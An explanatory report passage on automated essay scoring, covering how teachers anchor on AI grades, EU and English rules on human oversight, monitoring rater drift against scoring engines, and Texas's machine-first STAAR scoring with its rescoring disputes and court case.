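The simplest safeguard is to make the teacher enter a score before seeing the machine's. The teacher may still change it afterwards, but the school has both the original and final scores and can measure how far its teachers move. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* describes this order and the alternative of starting from the model's grades, but tests neither. The closest support is Ofqual's 2015 study, in which pairs of examiners who marked separately and then discussed their differences came nearest to the estimated true mark. However, those were two people exchanging reasons after each had marked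 the whole script with care, and a busy teacher could enter any number just to see the machine's score.

Another approach is to show comments but no score. Teachers who used Colleague AI would probably welcome this, since they valued its comments more than its scores. But a comment often reveals the tool's assessment. For example, "What kind of substitutes are they?" implies that the student's answer is incomplete. The English studies of sighted marking didn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the comments.

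A tool can also flag an essay only when the teacher's score and the machine's differ widely. The GRE uses the same check, but there a different person does the second reading. In the earlier error model, a one-point threshold would flag about seven essays in a class of 30 and miss about a third of the teacher's large errors. To limit anchoring, the tool could prompt the teacher to reread the essay without revealing the machine's score or whether it was higher or lower. However, researchers have tested the check with a fresh rater, who has no earlier score to defend, and a teacher rereading an essay may just confirm the first grade. If the tool used a language model that bunches its marks in the middle of the scale, the flags would fall mostly on the best and worst essays, and a teacher who deferred to the machine would pull those grades towards the middle.

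Seeding means mixing in a few deliberately wrong scores to see whether the grader notices. Testing programs already do something similar when they give raters essays with agreed scores. The Greek experiment was in effect a seeding test, and on average the teachers corrected only about half of the error. Seeding has limited power as a routine check on one teacher. A teacher who catches 80% of wrong scores would catch all five seeded ones only 33% of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor checking. A teacher who catches half of them would catch all five only 3% of the time. The school would also need to use old essays, or correct the seeded scores before any student received them.

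### Time saved and steadier grading

A teacher who resists all of the tool's suggestions will lose some good advice. In the earlier error model, moving halfway towards an equally accurate machine score makes a teacher's score more accurate. In a classroom, where only one grade counts, this gain in accuracy may matter more than keeping the teacher's score independent.

Assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial said that the AI caught student mistakes they had overlooked. Some said that disagreeing with it made them reread the rubric or ask the instructor what an item meant. Before the trial, one assistant expected a "thoughtful" solution to come with a full explanation, while another accepted a solution that the student had only named. Clearer rubric items could resolve such differences without AI, but disagreements with the AI helped show which items were unclear.

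The assistants had all earned an A or A+ in the course and spent a semester training to give feedback. The trial therefore provides little evidence about novices, who may gain more from a good suggestion but may also be less able to reject a bad one. In the pathology experiment described earlier, more experienced people relied less on the AI.

FeedbackWriter did not save time either. Assistants spent about as long on each essay with it as without it, though their comments were much longer, averaging 286 words with the tool and 157 without. Some teachers using Colleague AI did report saving time, but one mathematics teacher added that this was true only if the comments matched what the teacher would have written, since otherwise the work had to be redone. Grading may go faster when teachers check less, so a school that reports time savings should also measure how many wrong suggestions its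 teachers accept.

The industry's case rests on larger claims. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project with more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses, in which people reviewed the responses the system was less confident about. It doesn't name the project, specify the type of question, or explain what counted as agreement. If the mark scale was short, 91% could be unremarkable.

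### Rules that rely on a human reviewer

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists software for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk at every level from school to university. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

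Knowing that the AI can be wrong seems to be a weak safeguard. FeedbackWriter's assistants all said they kept this in mind, but they still seem to have left some of the AI's mistakes in place. Article 14 does not require graders to score an essay before seeing the AI's suggestion, or set a share of wrong suggestions that overseers must catch. It generally requires at least two people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, but it has no such rule for grades.

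The Act may nevertheless favour tools that act only after the teacher has graded. As adopted in 2024, it exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, including those that only look for departures from a person's earlier pattern of decisions. Its introductory text gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading. A tool that compares scores only after the teacher has graded might qualify, while one that fills in the rubric first almost certainly would not.

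England's rule is narrower. Its exams regulator, Ofqual, told exam boards in September 2023 that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that marking decisions require human judgment, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the exam board Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition of an assessor behind the rule, "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway also applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

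In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) called AI "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking but promising for quality assurance and training markers. Those uses include checking marks a person has already given. Ofqual published a new version of its policy on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and growth, but said in its announcement that the regulatory approach "remains the same" (reposted by BATOD, a teachers' association, as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

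It is hard to tell when a person has really marked something. If a teacher accepts 30 proposed marks in five minutes, the teacher has formally approved each one, but the marks are the machine's. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a 2026 working paper for Ofqual, Joanna Williamson treats using AI as the *primary* marker as non-compliant too, which comes closer to covering this case. She writes that how much human involvement is enough remains a key question for the regulator.

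According to HeadTopics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, lets teachers use tools such as ChatGPT to help mark coursework, provided that AI is never the sole or primary marker. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, objects that teachers have no training in this, that they can use any software they like, and that there is no evidence that general chatbots mark fairly. The Council replies that expert human involvement must remain in place. A school could support that assurance by having teachers record their own mark before they open the chatbot, which would at least show whether they changed it afterwards.

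## Can machine scores show when human raters drift or tire?

A rater can become slightly harsher over a week without giving any score that looks wrong. If the rater's scores drop by a fifth of a point on average, most still fall within the discrepancy threshold, so checking essays one at a time reveals little. Averaging the gap between the rater's scores and an engine's over a few hundred essays can reveal the change. Testing programs also still rely on other ways of monitoring raters that they used long before they had engines.

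### Watching raters without a machine

*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010), an article for ETS, describes the usual routine for monitoring raters. At the start of every shift, raters score a calibration set, a group of essays with agreed scores. Those who fail are retrained and can try once more, and those who fail again can't score during that shift. Raters who pass work in teams of six to ten under a scoring leader, who rereads a random sample of each rater's essays. If a problem persists, the program can cancel all the rater's scores and have others rescore the essays.

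Programs also hide essays with agreed scores among the ordinary ones. At least two experts confirm each score, and nothing should mark these essays as tests. But the experts choose clear examples of each score level, so a rater whose idea of the border between a 3 and a 4 has moved may still score them all correctly. Double-scoring covers borderline essays, but it misses errors that both raters share.

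To detect a change between years, programs have current raters rescore old essays, which is called trend scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that the usual analysis can raise false alarms because programs often pick equal numbers of old essays from each score level, even when some levels are much rarer. Suppose essays can get only a 1 or a 2, and 80% got a 1. Suppose also that, because raters are not perfectly consistent, a second rater in the same year would have raised 10% of the 1s and lowered 40% of the 2s. Each group makes up 8% of all essays, so the average would not have changed. But in a sample with equal numbers of 1s and 2s, the same inconsistency would lower the average, which could be mistaken for a change in the raters.

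The program now picks 50 old essays that were scored 1 and 50 that were scored 2, and equally strict raters score them again. Five essays go up a point and 20 go down a point, so the average falls from 1.5 to 1.35. A standard significance test would show a significant drop, which would be misread as the raters having become harsher.

Donoghue and Sgammato instead compare the new scores with second scores from the original year, one score level at a time. In the example, 40% of the essays first scored 2 would get a lower score both times, so the comparison would show no drift. In their simulations, this method raised false alarms about 2% of the time or less, regardless of how the program had chosen the essays. But it requires ordinary double-scored essays from the original year, and a program that uses a machine check has few of them.

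Calibration takes time that raters could spend scoring, so ETS tested whether GRE raters need it every day. Wendler and colleagues had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each, all from one of the two prompt types. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three scoring days, and the researchers concluded that less frequent calibration was unlikely to reduce accuracy. New raters might need it more often. The mix of essay scores in the study may not have matched the mix in live scoring.

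### What happens during a shift

Calibration tests raters when they are fresh, so it can't detect what happens to their scoring after several hours. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017), Zhao, Andersson and colleagues studied 88 raters who scored 67,500 short English essays over five days for a 2011 university entrance exam in a Chinese province. A computer distributed the essays at random, so the scores a rater had just given should not have predicted the next score.

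Raters' previous scores did predict their next one. The researchers counted how many of a rater's previous nine scores were high, meaning 16 or more out of 20. After adjusting for each student's other English marks and each rater's general severity, they found that an essay that followed nine high scores got about 1.8 points more than one that followed none, or 40% of a standard deviation. Nine high scores in a row occurred in only 0.2% of cases. The more common contrast, between four high scores and one, went with a difference of about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation.

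The size of the effect varied widely between raters, from almost nothing to 4.5 points for nine high scores against none, and seven of the 88 raters showed no detectable effect. More experienced raters were less susceptible. Raters were more susceptible if their scores more often differed from a colleague's by four points or more, which meant the essay needed a third reading.

Earlier experiments had mostly found the opposite, with average essays getting higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. Their raters were usually untrained and scored only a few essays. Zhao and colleagues suggest that trained raters who work fast on similar essays score partly automatically, and so stay close to their recent scores. A rater who was generous for an hour would produce much the same pattern, so some of the effect may be short-term drift. Either way, the 0.6-point effect is far smaller than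 the four-point gap that triggered a third reading.

Evidence on tiredness comes from speaking tests. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters under four combinations of shift length and session length. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers to TOEFL speaking tasks, and the researchers measured accuracy on the 5,446 that had agreed scores. Raters on shorter shifts or in shorter sessions were on average faster, more accurate and more consistent. A six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions gave the best accuracy and consistency, though accuracy was high overall. Reading essays may tire people differently from listening to short recordings.

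### Tracking the gap between rater and engine

A scoring engine applies the same formula to the first essay of the day and the last. A program can therefore subtract the engine's score $M$ from the rater's score $H$ on each essay and average the result over the rater's $n$ essays for the day:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - M_i) \qquad\qquad \text{standard error of } \bar{D} = \frac{\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

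Here $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the gap on single essays, and the standard error is how much the daily average typically varies by chance. In the earlier error model, the rater and the engine each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so $\sigma_D$ is about 0.85.

If an engine usually scores a tenth of a point below people, the normal average gap (human minus machine) is +0.10, and the testing program looks for a change from that. In this invented example, a rater scores 150 essays a day, so the standard error of the rater's average gap for the day is 0.07 points. The other raters score so many essays that chance barely affects their average.

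| Day | This rater minus engine | Other raters minus engine | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.02 | 0.3 |
| Tuesday | +0.06 | +0.11 | −0.05 | −0.7 |
| Wednesday | −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −1.7 |
| Thursday | −0.12 | +0.09 | −0.21 | −3.0 |
| Friday | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 | −3.6 |

The rater has become about a fifth of a point harsher by Thursday, while the others haven't changed. Control charts, which factories use to track product quality, plot daily figures like these against limits set two or three standard errors from the normal value. If a program monitors 100 raters whose scoring hasn't changed, a limit of two standard errors would wrongly flag about five of them every day, while a limit of three would flag one about every four days.

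A stricter limit requires more essays. A shift of 0.2 points equals three standard errors after about 162 essays, but with that number the rater would cross the limit only half the time, because chance moves the observed average up or down. The table gives the number of essays needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting the shift:

| Shift in severity | Limit of two standard errors | Limit of three standard errors |
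|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 580 | 1,060 |
| 0.2 points | 145 | 265 |
| 0.3 points | 65 | 120 |
| 0.5 points | 23 | 43 |

The raters in the Chinese exam each gave about 330 scores a day, so at that pace 265 essays would take less than a day. Raters of longer essays would probably need several days.

Real scores can be less noisy than those in the error model. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) examined an engine that New Zealand's qualifications authority built and uses to support quality checks on marked responses. Students' writing gets a mark from 1 to 4 on each of four elements. The standard deviations and correlations in the review imply that, on one prompt, the gap between human and engine marks for content had a standard deviation of only about 0.42 points. Detecting a 0.2-point shift under the stricter limit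 would then take about 65 essays. That shift is also a bigger change on a four-point scale than on a six-point one.

A hidden essay with an agreed score is more informative than an ordinary essay with an engine score, because the agreed score contains little error. In the error model, detecting a 0.2-point shift under the stricter limit would take about 130 hidden essays or 265 ordinary ones. But if only one essay in 20 is hidden, a rater has to score about 2,600 essays to reach 130 hidden ones. With engine scores, the program would detect the same drift after about a tenth as many essays, without paying for extra human readings.

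Tiredness is harder to detect in one rater. If a testing program compares a rater's first 50 essays of the day with the last 50, the standard error is 0.17 points, so even a half-point change would barely reach the stricter limit. Pooling 100 raters gives 5,000 essays at each end of the day and a standard error of 0.017, so a change of a tenth of a point would be easy to detect. The program could learn from the pooled data that its shifts are too long, but not which raters tire most.

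The daily average would also miss the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, because runs of high and low scores roughly cancel out. Zhao and colleagues had to estimate how good each essay was from the student's other marks. An engine could instead provide a score based on the essay itself, which doesn't depend on which essays the rater saw before it.

### How well the method works

In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (2014), ETS researchers Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer examined whether changes in the agreement between raters and e-rater were a plausible way to track human scoring on the GRE, an ETS test. They concluded that monitoring the discrepancies over time helps keep the meaning of the writing scores consistent. The GRE suits this method because e-rater already scores almost every essay.

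Wang and von Davier (2014), in *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, investigated several ways to monitor both human raters and e-rater, so that a testing program can detect and correct changes in severity. They noted that much about the engine's performance was still unknown. *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* (2018) takes a similar approach to speaking tests, using charts to track the scores of human raters and ETS's speech engine, SpeechRater.

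A stronger test is whether an engine identifies the same problem raters as human experts do. In *Human rater monitoring with automated scoring engines*, Shin, Wolfe and Wilson (2019) used data from a rater-training experiment in which every rater scored the same essays. They classified the raters twice, once against the experts' scores and once against the engine's. The two classifications agreed completely on severity, 93.1% of the time on whether a rater bunched scores in the middle, and only 66.4% on accuracy.

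The low figure for accuracy is expected, because accuracy depends on how widely a rater's scores scatter around the standard, and the engine's errors add to that scatter. Severity is an average, so the engine's errors on individual essays largely cancel out. A careful rater who notices a weak argument behind fluent prose will score the essay differently from the engine and may look inaccurate. Shin and colleagues warn that engine scores may not be stable enough to serve as the reference for several kinds of rater error at once, and their evidence comes from a single dataset.

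The amount of rater drift probably varies between programs. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that, over several administrations, essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the estimated effect on students' total scores was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a scoring contractor, so it has an interest in reporting stable scoring. The effect on essay scores could also be larger than the effect on total scores, which include other questions.

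Few if any published studies seem to test whether supervisors can detect a drifting rater sooner during live scoring by using an engine's scores than by using hidden essays or their own checks. The tenfold advantage in the example is therefore a calculation that nobody appears to have confirmed.

### When the gap moves but the raters haven't changed

A change of prompt can make a rater appear to drift. In the New Zealand data, human marks for content averaged 0.28 points above the engine's on one prompt and 0.04 above on another from the same week. A rater who moved from the first prompt to the second would seem about a quarter of a point harsher. A testing program can avoid this by comparing raters only with others scoring the same prompt.

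A change in who takes the test has a similar effect. Human scores on GRE issue essays written in China averaged 0.45 points below e-rater's, so if the share of these essays in a rater's queue rose from 10% to 30%, the average gap would move by about 0.09 points with no change in the rater. When a program assigns essays at random, the shift affects all raters about equally, so comparing a rater with colleagues still works. But if the gap changes for all raters, the program can't tell whether the candidates have changed or the whole group of raters has.

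Trend scoring can separate these explanations. The old essays haven't changed, and an unchanged engine will give them the same scores as before, so if current raters score them lower than earlier raters did, the raters have become harsher. A program that monitors raters with an engine therefore still needs a set of old essays, and has to choose and analyse them to avoid the false alarms Donoghue and Sgammato describe.

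Replacing the engine also makes it harder to detect changes in the markers. The New Zealand engine agreed with human markers better in 2025 than in a 2024 pilot, which Dong and colleagues think could be due to extra training in between. Comparing the gap between markers and engine across those two years would mix changes in the engine with changes in the markers. A program can avoid this by running the old and new engines on the same essays and resetting the normal gap. Donoghue and Sgammato note that comparisons between two engines, or between an engine and people, raise the same statistical issues as comparisons between years.

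Even if the engine is left unchanged, candidates' writing may change. If more candidates learn to write fluent, conventional prose with the help of chatbots, the engine's scores could rise while human scores stay the same, and raters would wrongly appear to have become harsher.

Finally, raters who try to match the engine hide their own drift. If they move their scores halfway towards the engine's, a shift of 0.2 points appears as 0.1. The program would be more likely to notice this if it also tracked how much the gap between each rater's scores and the engine's varies from essay to essay. A sudden fall in that variation could mean that the rater has improved or that the rater is predicting the engine's scores.

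Programs can weaken raters' incentive to match the engine by never judging them on their agreement with it. They would use the average gap between a rater's scores and the engine's only to choose whose essays a scoring leader rereads first. The leader would score those essays without seeing either earlier score, and the program would retrain the rater only if the leader's scores also showed that the rater's scoring had changed.

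## What happens when the machine scores school essays first and people check a sample?

Several school testing programs use machine-first scoring, in which an engine scores the essays and people read only some of them. When a program uses an engine to monitor its raters, people still score every essay. Texas has the fullest public record of how machine-first scoring works and what people dispute about it.

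The Texas test is STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, which students take from third grade into high school. The state uses the results to rate schools and districts from A to F, and years of failing ratings can lead to a state takeover. From 2023 the law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points, and the redesigned test has six to seven times as many written answers as before. Students wrote about 15.8 million of these answers in 2024, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). State law requires results within 21 days.

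The Texas Education Agency, which runs the test, began using a scoring engine in December 2023. The Texas Tribune reported the following spring that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The agency estimates the saving at $15 million to $20 million a year, or about a dollar for each written answer.

### How Texas chooses the essays that people read

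The Texas Education Agency told the Tribune that it gathered 3,000 responses, each scored twice by people, to develop its scoring engine. According to the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine scores every English-language response, and at least 25% then go to trained people. People score all the Spanish-language tests.

The quarter that people read is not a random quarter. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, gives the routes that 3.2 million essays took:

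| What happened to the essay | Share of essays | Whose score counted |
|---|---|---|
| Software gave it a zero under a fixed rule | 10.0% | The software's |
| Random selection | 9.0% | People's |
| Unusual in some way | 3.7% | People's |
| Engine had low confidence in its score | 16.5% | People's |
| None of these | About 61% | The engine's |

The fixed rules give a zero to essays that are blank, refuse the task, have eight words or fewer, are mostly in Spanish, consist mainly of repeated text, or copy at least 80% of their text from the passage or instructions. These essays are not sent to a person, and they also seem to be left out of the random sample, because the sample is almost exactly a tenth of the remaining essays, both overall and in the individual grades. The random check therefore can't show whether a person would have given any of them points.

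Expert scorers read unusual essays, such as those with many words that were absent from the training essays, or very short ones that got more than the minimum score.

A separate statistical model estimates confidence by predicting whether the engine's score will match the final human score. Essays in the lowest tenth go to people. Because the cut-off is a percentile, the model flags about a tenth of essays however accurate the engine is. The share in the table is higher because the state used two versions of the engine in 2024 and each flagged its own tenth, with some overlap.

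Scorers do not see the engine's score. Two people score each essay that reaches them, giving up to three points for ideas and two for conventions such as grammar and spelling. The state adds their scores to make a total out of ten. If the two people are more than a point apart on either part, an expert's score, doubled, replaces theirs. The human score then replaces the engine's. A gap between the human and engine scores doesn't bring in another scorer, though it did on the GRE. The agency uses these gaps to monitor the engine every day.

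The random sample is also used to train the engine. A few days after testing closed in spring 2024, the state's contractor, Cambium, rebuilt the model for each question with newly scored essays from the sample, and the new version rescored every response. Officials have stressed that the engine does not learn from one response to the next, which is true of any single version. The new essay models drew on between 2,515 and 8,144 essays per question. These were mostly essays on which the two people had agreed, so they were probably easier to score than average, and testing the engine on the part held back would overstate its performance.

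The whole random sample is a better test, although some of its essays were also used to train the engine. The engine's QWK with the human scores on this sample was between .81 and .92, well above the usual minimum of .70, and average scores were within the usual limits. But the engine's score for ideas (out of six) differed from the human score by two or more points on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the grade.

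### Did the engine cause more zeros?

Complaints began with the first results. Lori Rapp, the superintendent in Lewisville, told the Tribune that her district saw a "drastic increase" in zeros on written answers in December 2023. The agency replied that most students who test in December are retaking the exam, and that the redesigned rubric allows a zero for an incoherent answer, whereas previously only missing or unscorable answers got zeros.

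The rubric had a large effect before the state used machine scoring. About 54% of fourth graders in Houston scored zero on the writing in 2023, compared with about 5% in 2021, according to Texas Public Radio's *Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer* (2024). The test had also moved online, and students had lost learning time in the pandemic.

The new rubric can't explain what happened next, because it was already in use in spring 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025* compares that year, when people scored every essay, with spring 2024:

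| High-school test | Essays scored zero, 2023 | Essays scored zero, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| English I | 25% | 40% |
| English II | 25% | 31% |

The agency's explanation is that an essay question can be harder in one year than in another, and the random sample offers some support for this. On English I in 2024, people who hadn't seen the engine's scores gave the sampled essays an average of 4.39 out of ten, and the engine gave them 4.36. On English II the engine gave slightly higher scores than the people did. If the engine had been giving many undeserved zeros, its average should have been lower than theirs.

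The human check has two gaps. The fixed rules gave zeros to about 12% of English I essays in 2024, and the random sample apparently left those essays out. A person would probably give a zero to an eight-word essay too, but some of the essays that copied heavily from the passage may have deserved a point or two. The sample also compares the engine only with the people who scored in 2024. If they were harsher than the 2023 scorers, the engine would have learned to score more harshly too. Rescoring a set of 2023 essays, known as trend scoring, would test this.

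### Why rescoring raises so many scores

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the response. The district pays $50 if the score does not improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. Districts have used this right far more as they have learned about it:

| Spring | Requests, reading tests | Share raised | Dallas's requests | Share of Dallas's raised |
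|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | More than 4,600 answers | About 43% |
| 2025 | 21,620 | 28% | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | 21% | More than 5,100 tests | 34% |

The statewide requests come from Menchaca (2026), *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, and the last Dallas figure comes from KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The earlier Dallas figures and the 28% come from Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The 28% was counted before the agency had finished its reviews. Dallas's total for 2024 exceeds the state's, so the two must count different things, perhaps answers in several subjects for Dallas and reading tests for the state.

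Stephanie Elizalde, Dallas's superintendent, said of the results, "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern." A third of scores went up on review, which does not prove that the engine is too harsh. The agency does not lower scores on review, and districts choose which tests to send in, so many scores would go up even if the engine were right on average.

Here is an invented example. An engine scores 3,000 essays, of which 1,000 deserve a 3, 1,000 a 4 and 1,000 a 5. It gives the deserved score 60% of the time, a point too low 20% of the time and a point too high 20% of the time, so it isn't biased. A human rescorer makes errors at the same rates. A district sends in every essay that the engine scored 4:

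| What the essay deserves | Essays the engine scored 4 | Rescorer gives more | Rescorer gives 4 again | Rescorer gives less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 600 | 120 | 360 | 120 |
| 5 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 440 | 280 |

The rescorer would raise 28% of the scores and lower 28%. Since the state keeps only the increases, the district sees 28% go up and none go down. (The match with the 2025 statewide figure is an accident of the numbers chosen.)

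Districts get a larger share of scores raised when they choose carefully which essays to send for rescoring. If teachers read the essays first and send only the 200 that deserve a 5 and 200 of those that deserve a 4, the rescorer raises half of the 400. Every engine and every rater scores some essays too low, and a teacher who can tell a good essay from a poor one will find the ones the engine underscored.

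KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports widely varying results from districts around San Antonio. Somerset sent in four tests, and three scores went up. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City sent in 597, and 144 scores changed. Scores changed on 29% of its tests from grades 3 to 8 and 8% of those from high school. Northside sent in 60, and three reached a higher performance level, which is a stricter measure than gaining a point. North East reviewed its students' scores and sent in none. Statewide, the share of successful requests fell from 28% to 21% as the number of requests tripled. This would happen if districts had sent the most doubtful essays first.

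A better clue is who gave the original score. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, and people had given 42% of them. In 2024 people gave only about 28% of the scores on all written answers. If the 2026 share was similar and districts challenged human and engine scores at the same rate, a human score was nearly twice as likely as an engine score to go up on review. This suggests that much of the change in scores comes from the ordinary difficulty of scoring essays. It doesn't show that people score worse than the engine, because the essays sent to them include the hardest ones to score.

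The 2025 third-grade results are harder to attribute to chance and selection. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% went up, nearly 40% of them by four or more points out of ten. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted went up. Ordinary disagreement between scorers rarely produces a four-point gap, but with more than 350,000 third graders, even rare errors could account for a few hundred requests. The fixed rules are another possible cause. Under them, almost 16% of third-grade essays got a zero in 2024, the highest share of any grade, and an essay that wrongly got an automatic zero could gain several points when a person read it. Elizalde asked, "What happened in third grade?" Having people score a random sample of third-grade essays, including the automatic zeros, would help answer that.

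Even when score increases are only noise, they matter to students. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests sent in during 2025 came back higher, and seven students went from failing English to passing. The principal doubted that many parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 themselves. Whether students gain from rescoring therefore depends partly on whether their district has the staff to look for low scores and the money to pay for unsuccessful requests. If the state charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts paid about $2.6 million, a noticeable fraction of the engine's savings.

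### What the court decided

Texas school districts sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing that year's ratings, arguing, among other complaints, that the automated scoring was unreliable. The trial judge blocked the ratings, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision on 3 July 2025.

The districts' witnesses had testified that many tests received higher scores when people rescored them. Chief Justice Scott Brister answered that this proves only that the two scores differed, and either could be wrong. He also found that the districts had offered no expert evidence against the engine. The state's witnesses included Andrew Ho, a Harvard specialist in educational measurement who sits on the committee that advises Texas on its tests. Ho testified that automated scoring does better than having another person read the essay.

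Brister's point about rescoring is correct for a single essay but weaker for a large number of them. If the engine were too harsh, people would on average give a random sample of essays higher scores than it did. Districts couldn't test this with essays they had picked themselves, but the state tests it every year with a random sample, and the 2024 results favoured the engine.

The court dismissed the case because the education commissioner is immune from such suits unless he breaks the law, and the law doesn't mention scoring by hand or by machine. The court did not rule that the engine is accurate. It called the reliability of automated scoring important and highly technical, but said the question didn't determine whether the suit could go ahead. A dissenting judge would have let the districts seek more evidence first, and the evidence they had requested included spreadsheets of rescoring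 requests.

### Rereading essays just below the line

The legislature responded in September 2025 with House Bill 8. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the law requires automatic human rescoring of certain reading and writing tests starting in the 2027–28 school year. (ECR stands for extended constructed response, the agency's term for an essay.) The agency started early, with the December 2025 tests. A person now rescores the essay, at no cost to the district, if the student's total score is within one point of the next of the four performance levels (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

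In Northside, the process applied to 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. It has people reread the essays where a single point matters most, and it helps students whose districts would never have asked for a rescore. It also changed which rescores districts pay for. One district told the Tribune that it had sent in essays two points short of a level because the state was now rereading those one point short.

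Rereading only the essays just below the passing score raises the pass rate even though nobody's writing has improved. In the invented example, if 5 is the passing score, the rescorer raises 280 of the 1,000 essays that the engine scored 4 to a pass. Some essays that the engine scored 5 would get a 4 from a rescorer, but nobody rereads those. Part of any gain between 2025 and 2026 could come from this one-sided rereading. A program that wanted accurate results for both groups would also reread the essays that just passed, and some students would lose their passes.

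Another set of corrections, in September 2026, gave about 27,200 students extra credit on the reading tests and raised the ratings of five districts and nine campuses. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) explains that the corrected answers were "text entry" responses, in which a student types a word, number or phrase. Experts decided to accept some that the original scoring rules had rejected, such as "ferst" for "first". The engine, which scores only the longer answers, had not scored any of these.

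The present arrangement may not last. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* on House Bill 8, a new test, the Student Success Tool, will replace STAAR in 2027–28. Menchaca reports in *Texas Dems vowed seismic education change* that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race in November 2026, opposes both tests but would need the legislature to change the law.

### What a 10% sample can miss

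Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025. The state uses an engine to score essays on its school tests, the MCAS, and people check about 10% of them. That summer, a teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the students' essays. The state then found about 1,400 wrong scores among roughly 750,000 essays and attributed them to a technical fault.

That is about one essay in 540. A random 10% sample contains 75,000 essays, so on average it would include 140 of the misscored ones. If the sampling worked as described, people had almost certainly read more than a hundred misscored essays before the teacher in Lowell reported the problem.

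They could still have missed the pattern, because people and engines often disagree. In Texas, their scores for ideas differed by at least two points on roughly one essay in ten. At that rate, a sample of 75,000 would contain about 7,500 large disagreements even if nothing were wrong. Another 140 would raise the rate from 10.0% to 10.2%, while in Texas it ranges from 7% to 13% between questions. The average score would show even less, dropping by less than 0.01 points if each of the 140 essays had lost five points.

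Suppose the fault had affected a single batch of 7,000 essays and spoiled the scores on a fifth of them. The sample would contain about 700 essays from that batch, and 28% of those would show large disagreements instead of 10%. A contractor would see this quickly if it compared disagreement rates by batch, question and day, but not if it watched only the statewide figures. Sorting disagreements by size would also help, since a zero from the engine on an essay that a person scores 6 is much rarer than a two-point difference.

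If a class has five misscored essays, there is a 59% chance that a 10% sample includes none of them. The teacher, however, can read all five and knows how those students usually write. The complaints and rescoring requests in Texas can therefore serve as a second monitoring system. They are a poor measure of the engine's average accuracy, because teachers select the essays, but they are good at finding clusters of errors that a random sample is spread too thinly to detect.

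Checking a sample corrects few scores. With the error sizes used in earlier examples, 1,000 randomly chosen essays are enough to measure the average gap between an engine and people to within about 0.05 points. Reading ten times as many would narrow that margin, but every essay outside the sample would still keep the engine's score. Texas partly addresses this by also sending people the essays that the engine scores with low confidence, though that filter would miss errors the engine makes with high confidence.

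### New Jersey and Australia

New Jersey relies on machine scoring more heavily than Texas does, and its state tests are largely machine-only. When people read a smaller share of the essays, a program depends more on teachers and parents to notice strange scores and know how to challenge them.

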